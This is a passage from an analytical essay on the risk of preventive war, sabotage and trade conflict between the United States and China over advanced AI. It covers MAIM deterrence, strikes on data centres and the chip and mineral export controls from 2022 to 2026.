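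Making AI programmes harder to destroy would reduce both temptations. According to Clark, the RAND report recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if the route to AGI depends on very large ones. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military power. Resilience would lower an attacker's chance of success, and the countermeasures would give a country that loses the race less reason to attack, because it could keep more of what it has.

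### Nuclear weapons and mistaken beliefs

In an essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon himself argues that AGI is unlikely to give a state decisive power over a rival with nuclear weapons. The state would need to either destroy all of the rival's weapons in a first strike or build a near-perfect defence. In a first strike, it would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles. Thousands of steps would all have to work, and the state could not realistically test the whole operation. The rival could make this harder by building decoys. Even if the state had a perfect missile defence, the rival could deliver a bomb in other ways, such as smuggling it into a city in advance.

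Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the US population and a minuscule economy. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the far larger American arsenal has not forced it to stop developing them. Economic growth from AGI would not change that. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed government should set q low, because it can deter invasion and resist extortion on vital interests without its own AGI. An attacker should also expect a high c if its rival has nuclear weapons. Fearon concludes that fears of a decisive AGI lead do not justify pre-emptive attacks or intensive arms racing.

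Fearon states most of the limits of his argument himself. It would fail, for example, if AGI allowed highly effective mind control or let its owner take over the people who run a nuclear arsenal. He thinks policy discussion becomes hopeless once analysts can assume any capability that physics allows, because the only rational response would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. He also accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If AGI weakened the protection of existing arsenals, states would rush to restore it. He considers a planned first strike unlikely in the meantime, and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

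Governments may also disagree with Fearon about what AGI can do. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs and expectations matter more for stability than AGI's actual rate of progress or effects. He therefore advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he admits that the US government has little influence compared with companies that talk it up to attract investment.

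Even a state that believes AGI will be powerful will attack only if deterrence fails. Mueller points out that hostility between states is common but rarely leads to war, particularly over the past 80 years. He expects leaders to remain wary of a large war between great powers, which would clearly be very destructive. He is less confident that they will avoid small or covert attacks, such as the sabotage that underpins mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposed system of deterrence. A state might hide its responsibility for such an attack, and its rival would be unlikely to respond with nuclear weapons. A country losing the AI race might even accept retaliation in kind if it lost a minor part of its own AI industry but destroyed a major part of the leader's. A small attack can also grow into a war that neither side would have chosen at the start.

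China might not want to stop an American programme. Mueller suggests it could prefer to follow closely behind, steal the research and put the technology to use faster than the Americans do. Bombing the laboratories would then cut off the research it was stealing. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. Both possibilities weaken the motive for attack, even if the two countries do not trust each other.

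### Those who see more danger

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same theory and finds a larger risk. It uses both of Fearon's obstacles to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, and it gives more weight to the commitment problem. That problem causes a war only if the shift in power is large and fast enough, so the strength of the argument depends on how decisive superintelligence would be. Fearon's nuclear argument is a reason to doubt that the shift would be large, whereas a forecast of fast takeoff mainly concerns its speed.

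Brundage thinks current approaches to AI will likely lead, by default, to an international crisis or something worse. He forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based work by 2027, and argues that competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. He warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. His forecast of a crisis covers accidents and misuse as well as war, so it does not directly contradict Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for preventive war alone.

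Sarah Kreps, in the collection that carries her name, thinks the danger lies in the period before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do or intend. The longer this period lasts, the more opportunities they have to miscalculate, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. In effect, the hazard Kreps describes depends on how advanced AI is, while Brundage's depends on how fast it is advancing, and both could exist at once. Kreps's recommendation also requires transparency, which states may be less willing to offer the harder they race.

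Vaynman and Volpe are less worried about a sudden change in the balance of power. They expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones close together and to be quite unsure how large any lead is or how long it will last. They think this uncertainty discourages dramatic action by making an attack look like a poor gamble, whereas Kreps fears that uncertainty can make a government imagine a threat. The effect probably depends on what the government is unsure about. It has less reason to attack if it is unsure whether its rival is ahead, but more reason if it is unsure whether it will have time to respond next year.

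### What CNAS recommends

By 2026, American policy analysts were openly discussing intervention against a Chinese AGI programme. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers how it would affect competition between the United States and China. It finds that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community in the way it guides Silicon Valley. Both findings should lower an American planner's estimate of q.

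Even so, CNAS warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict. It recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Intervention could take many forms, and a recommendation to study it is not a recommendation to attack. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Being able to steal the technology would make losing the race less damaging and so reduce the reason to attack.

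According to press coverage, the author, Jacob Stokes, went further and wrote that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. Government agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and consider the risk of a general war. The option has entered policy debate, but this is not evidence that any government has adopted it. The proposal may still affect the hazard, because Chinese officials can read it and some could conclude that conflict over AGI is harder to avoid than they had thought.

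### Stage, beliefs and the gap between rivals

CNAS divides the development of AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. In the first phase, the risk of a preventive attack should be low, because few leaders expect AI to be decisive soon and those who do can wait. The risk should rise as one state gets close, since its rival may see a last chance to act. If Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolies, the risk could peak again, at a higher level, after one state has AGI and sees its rival catching up. A decisive strategic advantage would make an attack hopeless for the weaker state but could make one easier for the stronger state. Once both have AGI, there is no monopoly left to prevent or preserve, though the states may still fight over other things.

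CNAS notes that the phases may blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither sudden nor observable. The risk of an attack would then depend on which phase governments believe they are in.

A government's beliefs could also make the danger of an attack rise suddenly as a rival's AI gradually gets closer. Suppose an analyst thinks that the government's q could be anything from 0 to 30 percent, all values equally likely. At p = 0.5 and a cost of 0.2, the chance that q exceeds the threshold rises from 14 percent when the AI is two years away to 59 percent when it is one year away, even though the government's opinion of what the AI will do has not changed. These are the chances that an attack would look worthwhile under the simplified assumptions, including that it succeeds. The chance that a government would order one is much smaller, because it would also have to trust its intelligence and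 believe that it could control the escalation.

An attack is probably most likely when the gap between rivals is moderate. If two states are weeks apart, neither can expect a lasting monopoly, so neither gains much from stopping the other. If one is many years ahead, it has no urgent reason to attack, and the other may lack the means. Between these extremes, a lead can look durable while the follower is still able to damage the leader's programme. The follower also has a reason to attack if the gap is widening, as does the leader if it is narrowing.

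A faster takeoff would make these gaps harder to interpret, because a three-month lead could matter little at the start and a great deal near the end. A large bombing campaign would need far more preparation than a cyberattack or sabotage, so an unexpectedly fast takeoff would favour the smaller operations, which Mueller considers harder to deter.

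## Sabotage, cyberattacks and strikes on AI infrastructure

A government unwilling to go to war over AI might still try to sabotage a rival's training run and deny it. The victim could be unsure whom to punish, or whether there had been an attack at all. How much such an attack would slow AI progress depends heavily on the target.

### What an attacker could hit

Data centres are the most visible target. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the largest ones give off too much heat for their owners to protect them easily by building underground. The delay from an attack depends on the share of computing power it destroys. In Davidson's simplest calculation, losing nine tenths of the chips for the largest training run causes a two-year delay. At the same growth rate, losing half causes a delay of seven months and losing a tenth a delay of about one month,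 before any repairs. Victims can usually tell who launched a missile, but they may not be able to tell who was behind a cyberattack or a suspicious fire.

Power stations and grid connections are about as easy to find. Cutting the power stops a training run without destroying the chips, so the delay lasts roughly as long as the repair, which took ten weeks in the invented Larch case. Power cuts also have innocent causes, which helps an attacker stay hidden. But the same grid may serve a town or an air base, so the victim could mistake the attack for something much larger than the attacker intended.

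Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A blockade is hard to disguise. It also leaves existing data centres running, so it would disrupt a five-year takeoff much more than a six-month one.

Model weights are the numbers that store what an AI model has learned. Stealing a copy of them narrows the gap between the two sides by speeding up the thief, while the owner keeps the original and may not notice the theft for months. Wildeford and Delaney judge in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. An intruder could also tamper with a model instead of copying it. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might merely claim to have tampered with one, since the United States might then be afraid to trust its own AI with military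 work.

Delaney's list of possible hostile acts also includes assassinating leading researchers, which he ranks as more severe than covert sabotage and less severe than missile strikes. Many of these researchers are publicly known. It is hard to estimate how much losing them would delay AI research, but the delay should shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

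*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on these weaknesses. The theory is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying.

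Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to disable the leading state's superintelligence project instead of waiting, because both possible outcomes threaten the rival's survival. The leading state might lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control, and then it could dominate everyone else.

States would respond in steps, each harder to deny than the last. They would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage that degrades training runs. If that fails, they could turn to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then to physical strikes, and finally to wider hostilities.

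Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the situation, because AI projects are exposed to sabotage and states can threaten it without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies would readily spy on a rival's AI and military cyber units would readily prepare attacks on data centres, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the response delay for a cyberattack could be very short, since much of the work would be done before any leader ordered one. But a leader may never order one, since agencies prepare for many attacks that never happen.

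MAIM is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence, because under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM the sabotage comes first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. There may be no attacks if MAIM deters everyone, but it calls for an attack when deterrence fails.

### The dispute over MAIM

A state needs to know how far a rival's AI project has got before it can decide whether to attack. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that it would know. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they can't easily observe a better algorithm, which may matter as much. Senior American policymakers and many AI developers said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A state could also wrongly conclude that a rival has made a breakthrough.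 If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, for example, Washington might think it was racing to superintelligence. More spying may not fix the problem, because agents who can monitor a project can also steal from it, and the rival can feed them false information.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes inspections and talks that would improve visibility. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it is also a concession about the chance of a shock, since a mistaken attack on a harmless project can still lead to retaliation against the projects that matter. They themselves say that poor visibility and the possibility of sudden breakthroughs would plausibly push states to escalate early.

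Wildeford and Delaney object that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a similar difficulty in an earlier proposal to enforce an AI treaty by air strikes on rogue data centres. The proposal assumes that other states can detect some level of progress, and that stopping a project at that level would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

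Hendrycks and Khoja answer that "intelligence recursion" is a usable red line, by which they mean a huge number of AI systems engineering the next generation with no human involvement. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. The comparison with the grid favors their argument, though, because everybody would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory could move from mostly automated to fully automated research without any outward change.

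If states did treat recursion as the line, the risk of attack would rise sharply at the point where AI takes over the research. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, so an unclear line would probably bring some attacks forward. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years. Even months might not be enough if the attacking government needs half a year to be sure what it is seeing.

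An attack might also achieve very little. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its AI programme. Halting would lose the state about as much as the sabotage would, so it may as well continue and hope that it isn't attacked.

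Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it never stops a determined state from building superintelligence, because that state would have to divert money from research to defences and might choose less risky methods. They add that if the state ignores every warning, its rivals at least learn what it intends. This seems right, and a delay of a few months is enough to count as a shock, but it is much less clear whether the delay would change who wins.

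The most serious worry is retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues fear that each side would be almost paranoid about the other and ready to attack on ambiguous evidence.

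Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states can start with small steps and leave time for talks. They also say MAIM works without attribution, because a developer fears losing its project no matter who destroys it. These answers partly conflict. A small attack can serve as a warning only if the victim knows who carried it out, and then the victim can retaliate. If nobody can trace the attack, the attacker is safer, but the victim may blame a software fault or the wrong country. If AI agents can break into systems without orders, the victim could not be sure that a government was behind an intrusion.

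In his review, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 percent that MAIM describes what will happen, assuming that the United States leads and China considers attacking. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying all three gives his estimate. Multiplying only the first two gives a 42 percent chance of a delay of at least six months, whether or not the United States backs down.

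These are one analyst's judgements, and Mazarr would presumably put the first number lower. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many gradual and uneven steps, with no single moment when one side could impose its will. He also thinks most reports on Chinese official thinking show no sense that strategic defeat is approaching.

Delaney's argument also implies that the danger is greatest when takeoff speed is moderate. China may not notice a very fast takeoff in time to act, and it has less to fear from a slow one because it can keep up. A takeoff lasting months to years could give the United States a frightening lead while leaving China time to attack. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

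### A game in which both sides choose sabotage

Root's RAND paper models a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, each country chooses once between cooperation and sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both choose sabotage even though economic growth is highest if they cooperate. A set of invented payoffs illustrates why, with the American payoff first in each cell and the Chinese payoff second.

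| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sabotage gives the United States a higher payoff whatever China does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if China sabotages. The same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might make possible, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Wonder weapons do so by raising the reward for getting ahead. The option of striking first makes waiting riskier, because a state that waits may lose the means to respond.

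In textbook game theory, repeated play often helps players cooperate. With the payoffs above, suppose that one act of sabotage ends restraint for good. Restraint is then the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. If a wonder weapon raises the payoff for successful sabotage from 4 to 10, that chance has to be at least 78 percent. A fast takeoff could easily push it below that level, since one side may win within a few rounds and leave the other no chance to punish it.

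The invented game can also show how Root's final extension, which adds the dangers of AI itself, might make cooperation possible. Suppose any sabotage also feeds a reckless race that lowers both countries' payoffs by 2. Sabotaging a restrained rival now yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But against a rival that is already sabotaging, restraint yields −2 and sabotage yields −1. Mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are therefore both stable, and each government does better by holding back only if it expects the other to do the same.

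### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware), the drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Several large Emirati banks and Careem, a ride-sharing and delivery company, reported disruptions.

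AWS divides each region into availability zones, which have separate buildings and power so that the region can survive the loss of one. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Bahrain lost one zone in March, and the loss of a second in April took the whole region offline. In September, AWS admitted that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). AWS was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

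Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). The claim remains unconfirmed, and the region had already been offline for three months.

The tests from the Larch case indicate fairly clearly that the March strikes were not capability-triggered. The United States and Israel had just attacked Iran, and Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American bases. Its Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS runs American military workloads there. AWS declined to comment on that, and a government at war has reasons to call its targets military, but the timing also supports a military motive. With slower AI progress, the war would very probably still have happened, and Gulf banks would still have needed cloud computing. The strikes may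 not count as a shock either, because the reported damage was to banking, delivery and other cloud services, with no sign of a delay to the most advanced AI models.

More than six months after the strikes, AWS had not restored either region, though repairs probably take longer during a war than in peacetime. Customers recovered much faster. Most of those in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the region went down, which supports Wildeford and Delaney's point that computing can move. A large training run would be harder to move than a bank's software because it needs thousands of linked chips that may not be available elsewhere.

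Iran was also already at war, so it had less to lose from another attack than a country at peace would. Its success against small neighbours doesn't show that China could destroy data centres across the United States, or would dare to try. Owners also adapt to the threat of attack. *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in the Times of Israel, says the Emirates are considering underground, blast-resistant and dispersed facilities for a major AI project. If they manage to build them, they will reduce one of the weaknesses on which MAIM depends.

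### Would anyone know?

Hendrycks and Khoja cite no case in which a state sabotaged an AI developer because of what it was building, which would be better evidence for a capability-triggered attack. They argue from motive and opportunity, including what they call "remarkably lax" security at most laboratories. Their argument makes theft and sabotage plausible, but we can't infer from it how often either happens.

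Public records would probably undercount these attacks. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer might mistake successful sabotage for a hardware fault. A company that discovered sabotage might keep quiet to avoid alarming its investors, and a government might do the same to protect its spies. The motive for theft can also be unclear, because a state may steal a model to make money or catch up rather than to slow its owner down. To show that AI progress caused a sabotage attack, investigators would need something like the written order in the Larch case.

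Even an accurate count of incidents so far would be a poor guide to the later stages of a takeoff. If Mazarr is right that Chinese officials do not yet see a strategic defeat coming, the main motive for sabotage is still weak, but it could become much stronger within months if they changed their minds.

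## American chip controls and Chinese mineral restrictions

Export controls are easier to study than sabotage because governments publish them and usually give a reason. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and China has restricted sales of minerals that chipmakers need. Some of these measures are responses to AI progress, others to tariffs, and many mainly to the other side's most recent action.

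### Two choke points

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train large AI models. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese firms. Under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US government claims authority over some goods that never enter the United States, so a foreign factory that uses American technology may need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer. US export controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from being idle much of the time.

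China's leverage over these minerals comes from refining. Gallium is mostly a by-product of aluminium production and germanium of zinc production, and China refines nearly all of the world's gallium and much of its germanium. The Business Times' *As Trump reins in China tech curbs* attributes China's power over rare earths, a group of seventeen metals, to converting ore into usable oxides and metals rather than to mining. Other countries have ore, but they would need years to build refineries.

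Power chips made of gallium nitride waste little electricity as heat, which makes them useful in a data centre's power supplies, and lasers made of gallium arsenide carry data between servers. Chipmakers add germanium to silicon to speed up transistors, and cable makers add it to the glass in optical fibres. Rare-earth magnets drive the motors in hard drives, cooling fans and chipmaking machines. Yttrium, another rare earth, protects the inside of machines that etch chips with plasma. China has also restricted antimony, which adjusts silicon's electrical properties, and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, which cut and polish silicon.

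An AI processor contains very little of any of these, and existing data centres would keep running without new supplies. A cut-off would mostly slow the construction of chip plants and data centres, and only once companies had used up their stocks. Like a blockade, it would therefore matter more in a long takeoff. A ban on sales to the United States would also miss much of the industry, because the most important factories are in Taiwan.

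### The measures and the answers

| Date | Measure | What it answered | Lag | Link to AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022 | US: licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools sold to China | No single Chinese measure | – | Direct |
| 3 Jul 2023 | China: licences for gallium and germanium | American, then Dutch, chip controls | 9 months; 3 days | Indirect |
| 17 Oct 2023 | US: controls on less powerful chips, more tools and more countries | Chinese workarounds | – | Direct |
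| 2 Dec 2024 | US: controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools; 140 listings | Gaps in earlier rules | – | Direct |
| 3 Dec 2024 | China: ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | The previous day's rules | 1 day | Indirect |
| 4 Apr 2025 | China: licences for seven rare earths | American tariffs | 2 days | None |
| 30 Sep 2025 | US: Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of listed firms | Evasion through subsidiaries | – | Unclear |
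| 9 Oct 2025 | China: much wider rare-earth controls | The Affiliates Rule | 9 days | Unclear |
| Nov 2025 | Both: one-year suspensions | Summit in Busan | About 10 days | Easing |
| Jan 2026 | US: case-by-case review of Nvidia H200 sales | China's hold over rare earths | Months | Easing |
| 8 Jun 2026 | US: more firms on a Pentagon blacklist | No single Chinese measure | – | Unclear |
| 22 Jun 2026 | China: export controls on ten American firms | The Pentagon list | 14 days | Unclear |
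| 9 Nov 2026 | Both: suspensions extended to 10 Jan 2027 | September agreement | Weeks | Easing |
| 16 Nov 2026 | US: licences for renting chips to Chinese firms abroad | Chinese workarounds | – | Direct |
| 24 Nov 2026 | China: mineral suspension extended to 27 Jan 2027 | Approaching expiry | – | Easing |

Sources sometimes give different dates for the same measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, dated its announcement of the rental rule 15 November, while most law firms give 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November. The bureau's notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives both 20 and 30 September for the original Affiliates Rule, but 20 September looks like a misprint. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* gives November 2027 as the end of the gallium suspension, a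 year after the original end date.

### How much of this AI progress caused

The American chip controls have the clearest link to AI. The first rule came nearly eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so officials were reacting to what they expected AI to become, not to public excitement about chatbots. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the controls since October 2022 as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim of the 2022 and 2023 rules was military advantage, which is compatible with a concern about AI.

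Later rules mention AI more openly. In October 2023 the bureau put 13 organisations on a trade blacklist for their work on chips and AI, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The December 2024 rules aimed to impair China's ability to make chips for uses including advanced weapons and AI, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

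With slower AI, the United States would probably still have restricted some Chinese technology companies. The Business Times reports that annual China-related additions to the US Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, had already risen from 47 in 2018 to 227 in 2020. But the United States would have had less reason to single out the chips in AI data centres. The wider campaign had other causes, and AI probably determined the target, as in the invented sabotage of Larch.

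The rental rule of November 2026 also passes the test, though domestic events may have affected its timing. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives rapid advances in cloud computing and "SI infrastructure" (SI is short for super intelligence) as the reason for the rule. The bureau announced it days after Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. His departure may have removed an obstacle, but it's unlikely to have prompted the rule, which is 132 pages long according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) and must have been in preparation for some time.

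China's gallium licences and its December 2024 ban are indirectly linked to AI capability. Voice of America (2026) reports that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for American restrictions on chip technology. If slower AI progress would have delayed those restrictions, it would have delayed the retaliation too. The ban would then count as a capability-triggered shock, provided it changed the pace of AI at all.

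China announced licensing rules for rare-earth exports in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. China would have objected to the tariffs even if AI had advanced more slowly, so the rules do not count as a shock that faster AI made more likely.

Four measures are hard to classify. The Affiliates Rule extended American restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, whatever its industry. China's response nine days later provided for case-by-case review of rare-earth exports for the most advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. China was evidently targeting AI to put pressure on the United States, but there is little sign that AI progress prompted it to act when it did. The Pentagon list of June 2026 included AI firms alongside makers of robots and electric vehicles, according to China Money Network's *China Counters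 US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026), and China's response targeted defence contractors, drone makers and two rare-earth producers.

Eleven of the measures in the table tightened trade. AI progress probably triggered four of them directly, or just over a third. Including the two measures China took in response to chip controls brings the total to six, or just over half. This range seems fair because a higher figure would require counting every doubtful case as a reaction to AI.

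The count weights all measures equally even though their effects differ, and most would not qualify as shocks. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the June 2026 controls largely symbolic for Chinese magnet exports. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its counterpart within about six weeks, too soon for either to have affected AI much.

### A reaction rule

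One can write each side's behaviour as a simple rule:

next restriction = r × rival's last restriction + g × importance of AI − own cost

The coefficient r is how strongly a government retaliates, and g is how strongly it responds to AI progress itself. If the total is zero or less, the government adds no new measures and may relax an existing one.

The lags between American and Chinese restrictions are short because China was retaliating. It responded within one day in December 2024, nine days in October 2025 and fourteen days in June 2026. A ministry can't design export controls in a day, so the Chinese government must have had measures ready. The Shanghai Metals Market analysis describes the June listing as a long-planned response. With delays this short, even a six-month AI takeoff would leave time for several rounds of restrictions and retaliation.

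The rental rule was a response to what companies had done. It can't have been retaliation of this kind, because China had extended its suspension of rare-earth controls only a week earlier. According to National Law Review, Chinese firms that could no longer buy the best chips rented time on them in other countries. An American rule of October 2023 had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. As AI became more valuable, Chinese firms had more reason to rent the chips and the American government had more reason to stop them.

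The cost term explains why American policy softened in 2025 even though AI progress did not slow. The Business Times analysis finds that China-related additions to the Entity List fell from a record 257 in 2024 to 131 in 2025. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. American industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. In January 2026 the bureau began to consider sales to China of the H200, a powerful but no longer leading Nvidia chip, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A hazard rate that depended only on AI's level or speed would have risen over this period.

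Suppose, with invented numbers, that China's r is 0.8 and its g is 0.5. The United States imposes a restriction of size 5, the importance of AI is 2, and China would lose 6 by breaking the truce. The total is 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 − 6 = −1, so China does nothing. If the truce collapses for other reasons and that loss falls to 3, China responds to the same American restriction with one of size 2. China would also retaliate if the truce held but the importance of AI rose to 6, since 4 + 3 − 6 = 1. A truce can therefore survive one chip rule but fail after an identical one a year later if AI has become more important.

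### Why it has stopped at truces

After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, each side suspended its newest restrictions for a year. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earths, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China separately suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the Busan deal to 10 January 2027, and on 9 November China extended its suspension of rare-earth restrictions to the same date, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

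The rental rule then strained the truce. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that on 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension of its gallium ban expire on 27 November, but the ministry extended the suspension for two months. A Chinese trade researcher in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) presented the extension as goodwill. China still kept its ban on sales to American military users and its general licensing requirements.

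The United States and China depend on each other, so both have reason to show restraint. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. Neither side thought the other was fully keeping the bargain. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and China's foreign ministry said the rental rule went against what the two governments had agreed.

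Controls also hurt the country that imposes them. According to The Business Times, Chinese exporters posted 43 public questions about export rules on the commerce ministry's website in the six years to 2024, and 135 in 2025. About 16 percent of the 2025 questions were complaints about problems such as delays and paperwork. Makers of pill boxes and printed billboards asked whether their small magnets needed a licence. In America, China's rare-earth controls threatened supplies to carmakers, aerospace firms and defence contractors, which gave the American government a reason to ease its own restrictions.

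Frequent summits also discourage retaliation, because a government that wants something from the next meeting has a reason not to spoil it. By late November, Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks China should hold off on reimposing rare-earth controls and negotiate with friendlier parts of the administration. In its announcement, the bureau described the rental rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign that the administration was split over whether to issue the rule.

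The truce covers only particular measures, so both governments can still open new disputes. In late November the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. On 30 November China announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots, starting on 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the controls as a tit-for-tat response to American robot restrictions in July. China may also have wanted to show displeasure over chips without endangering the minerals deal, but it cited the robots' military uses, and outsiders can't be sure of its motives.

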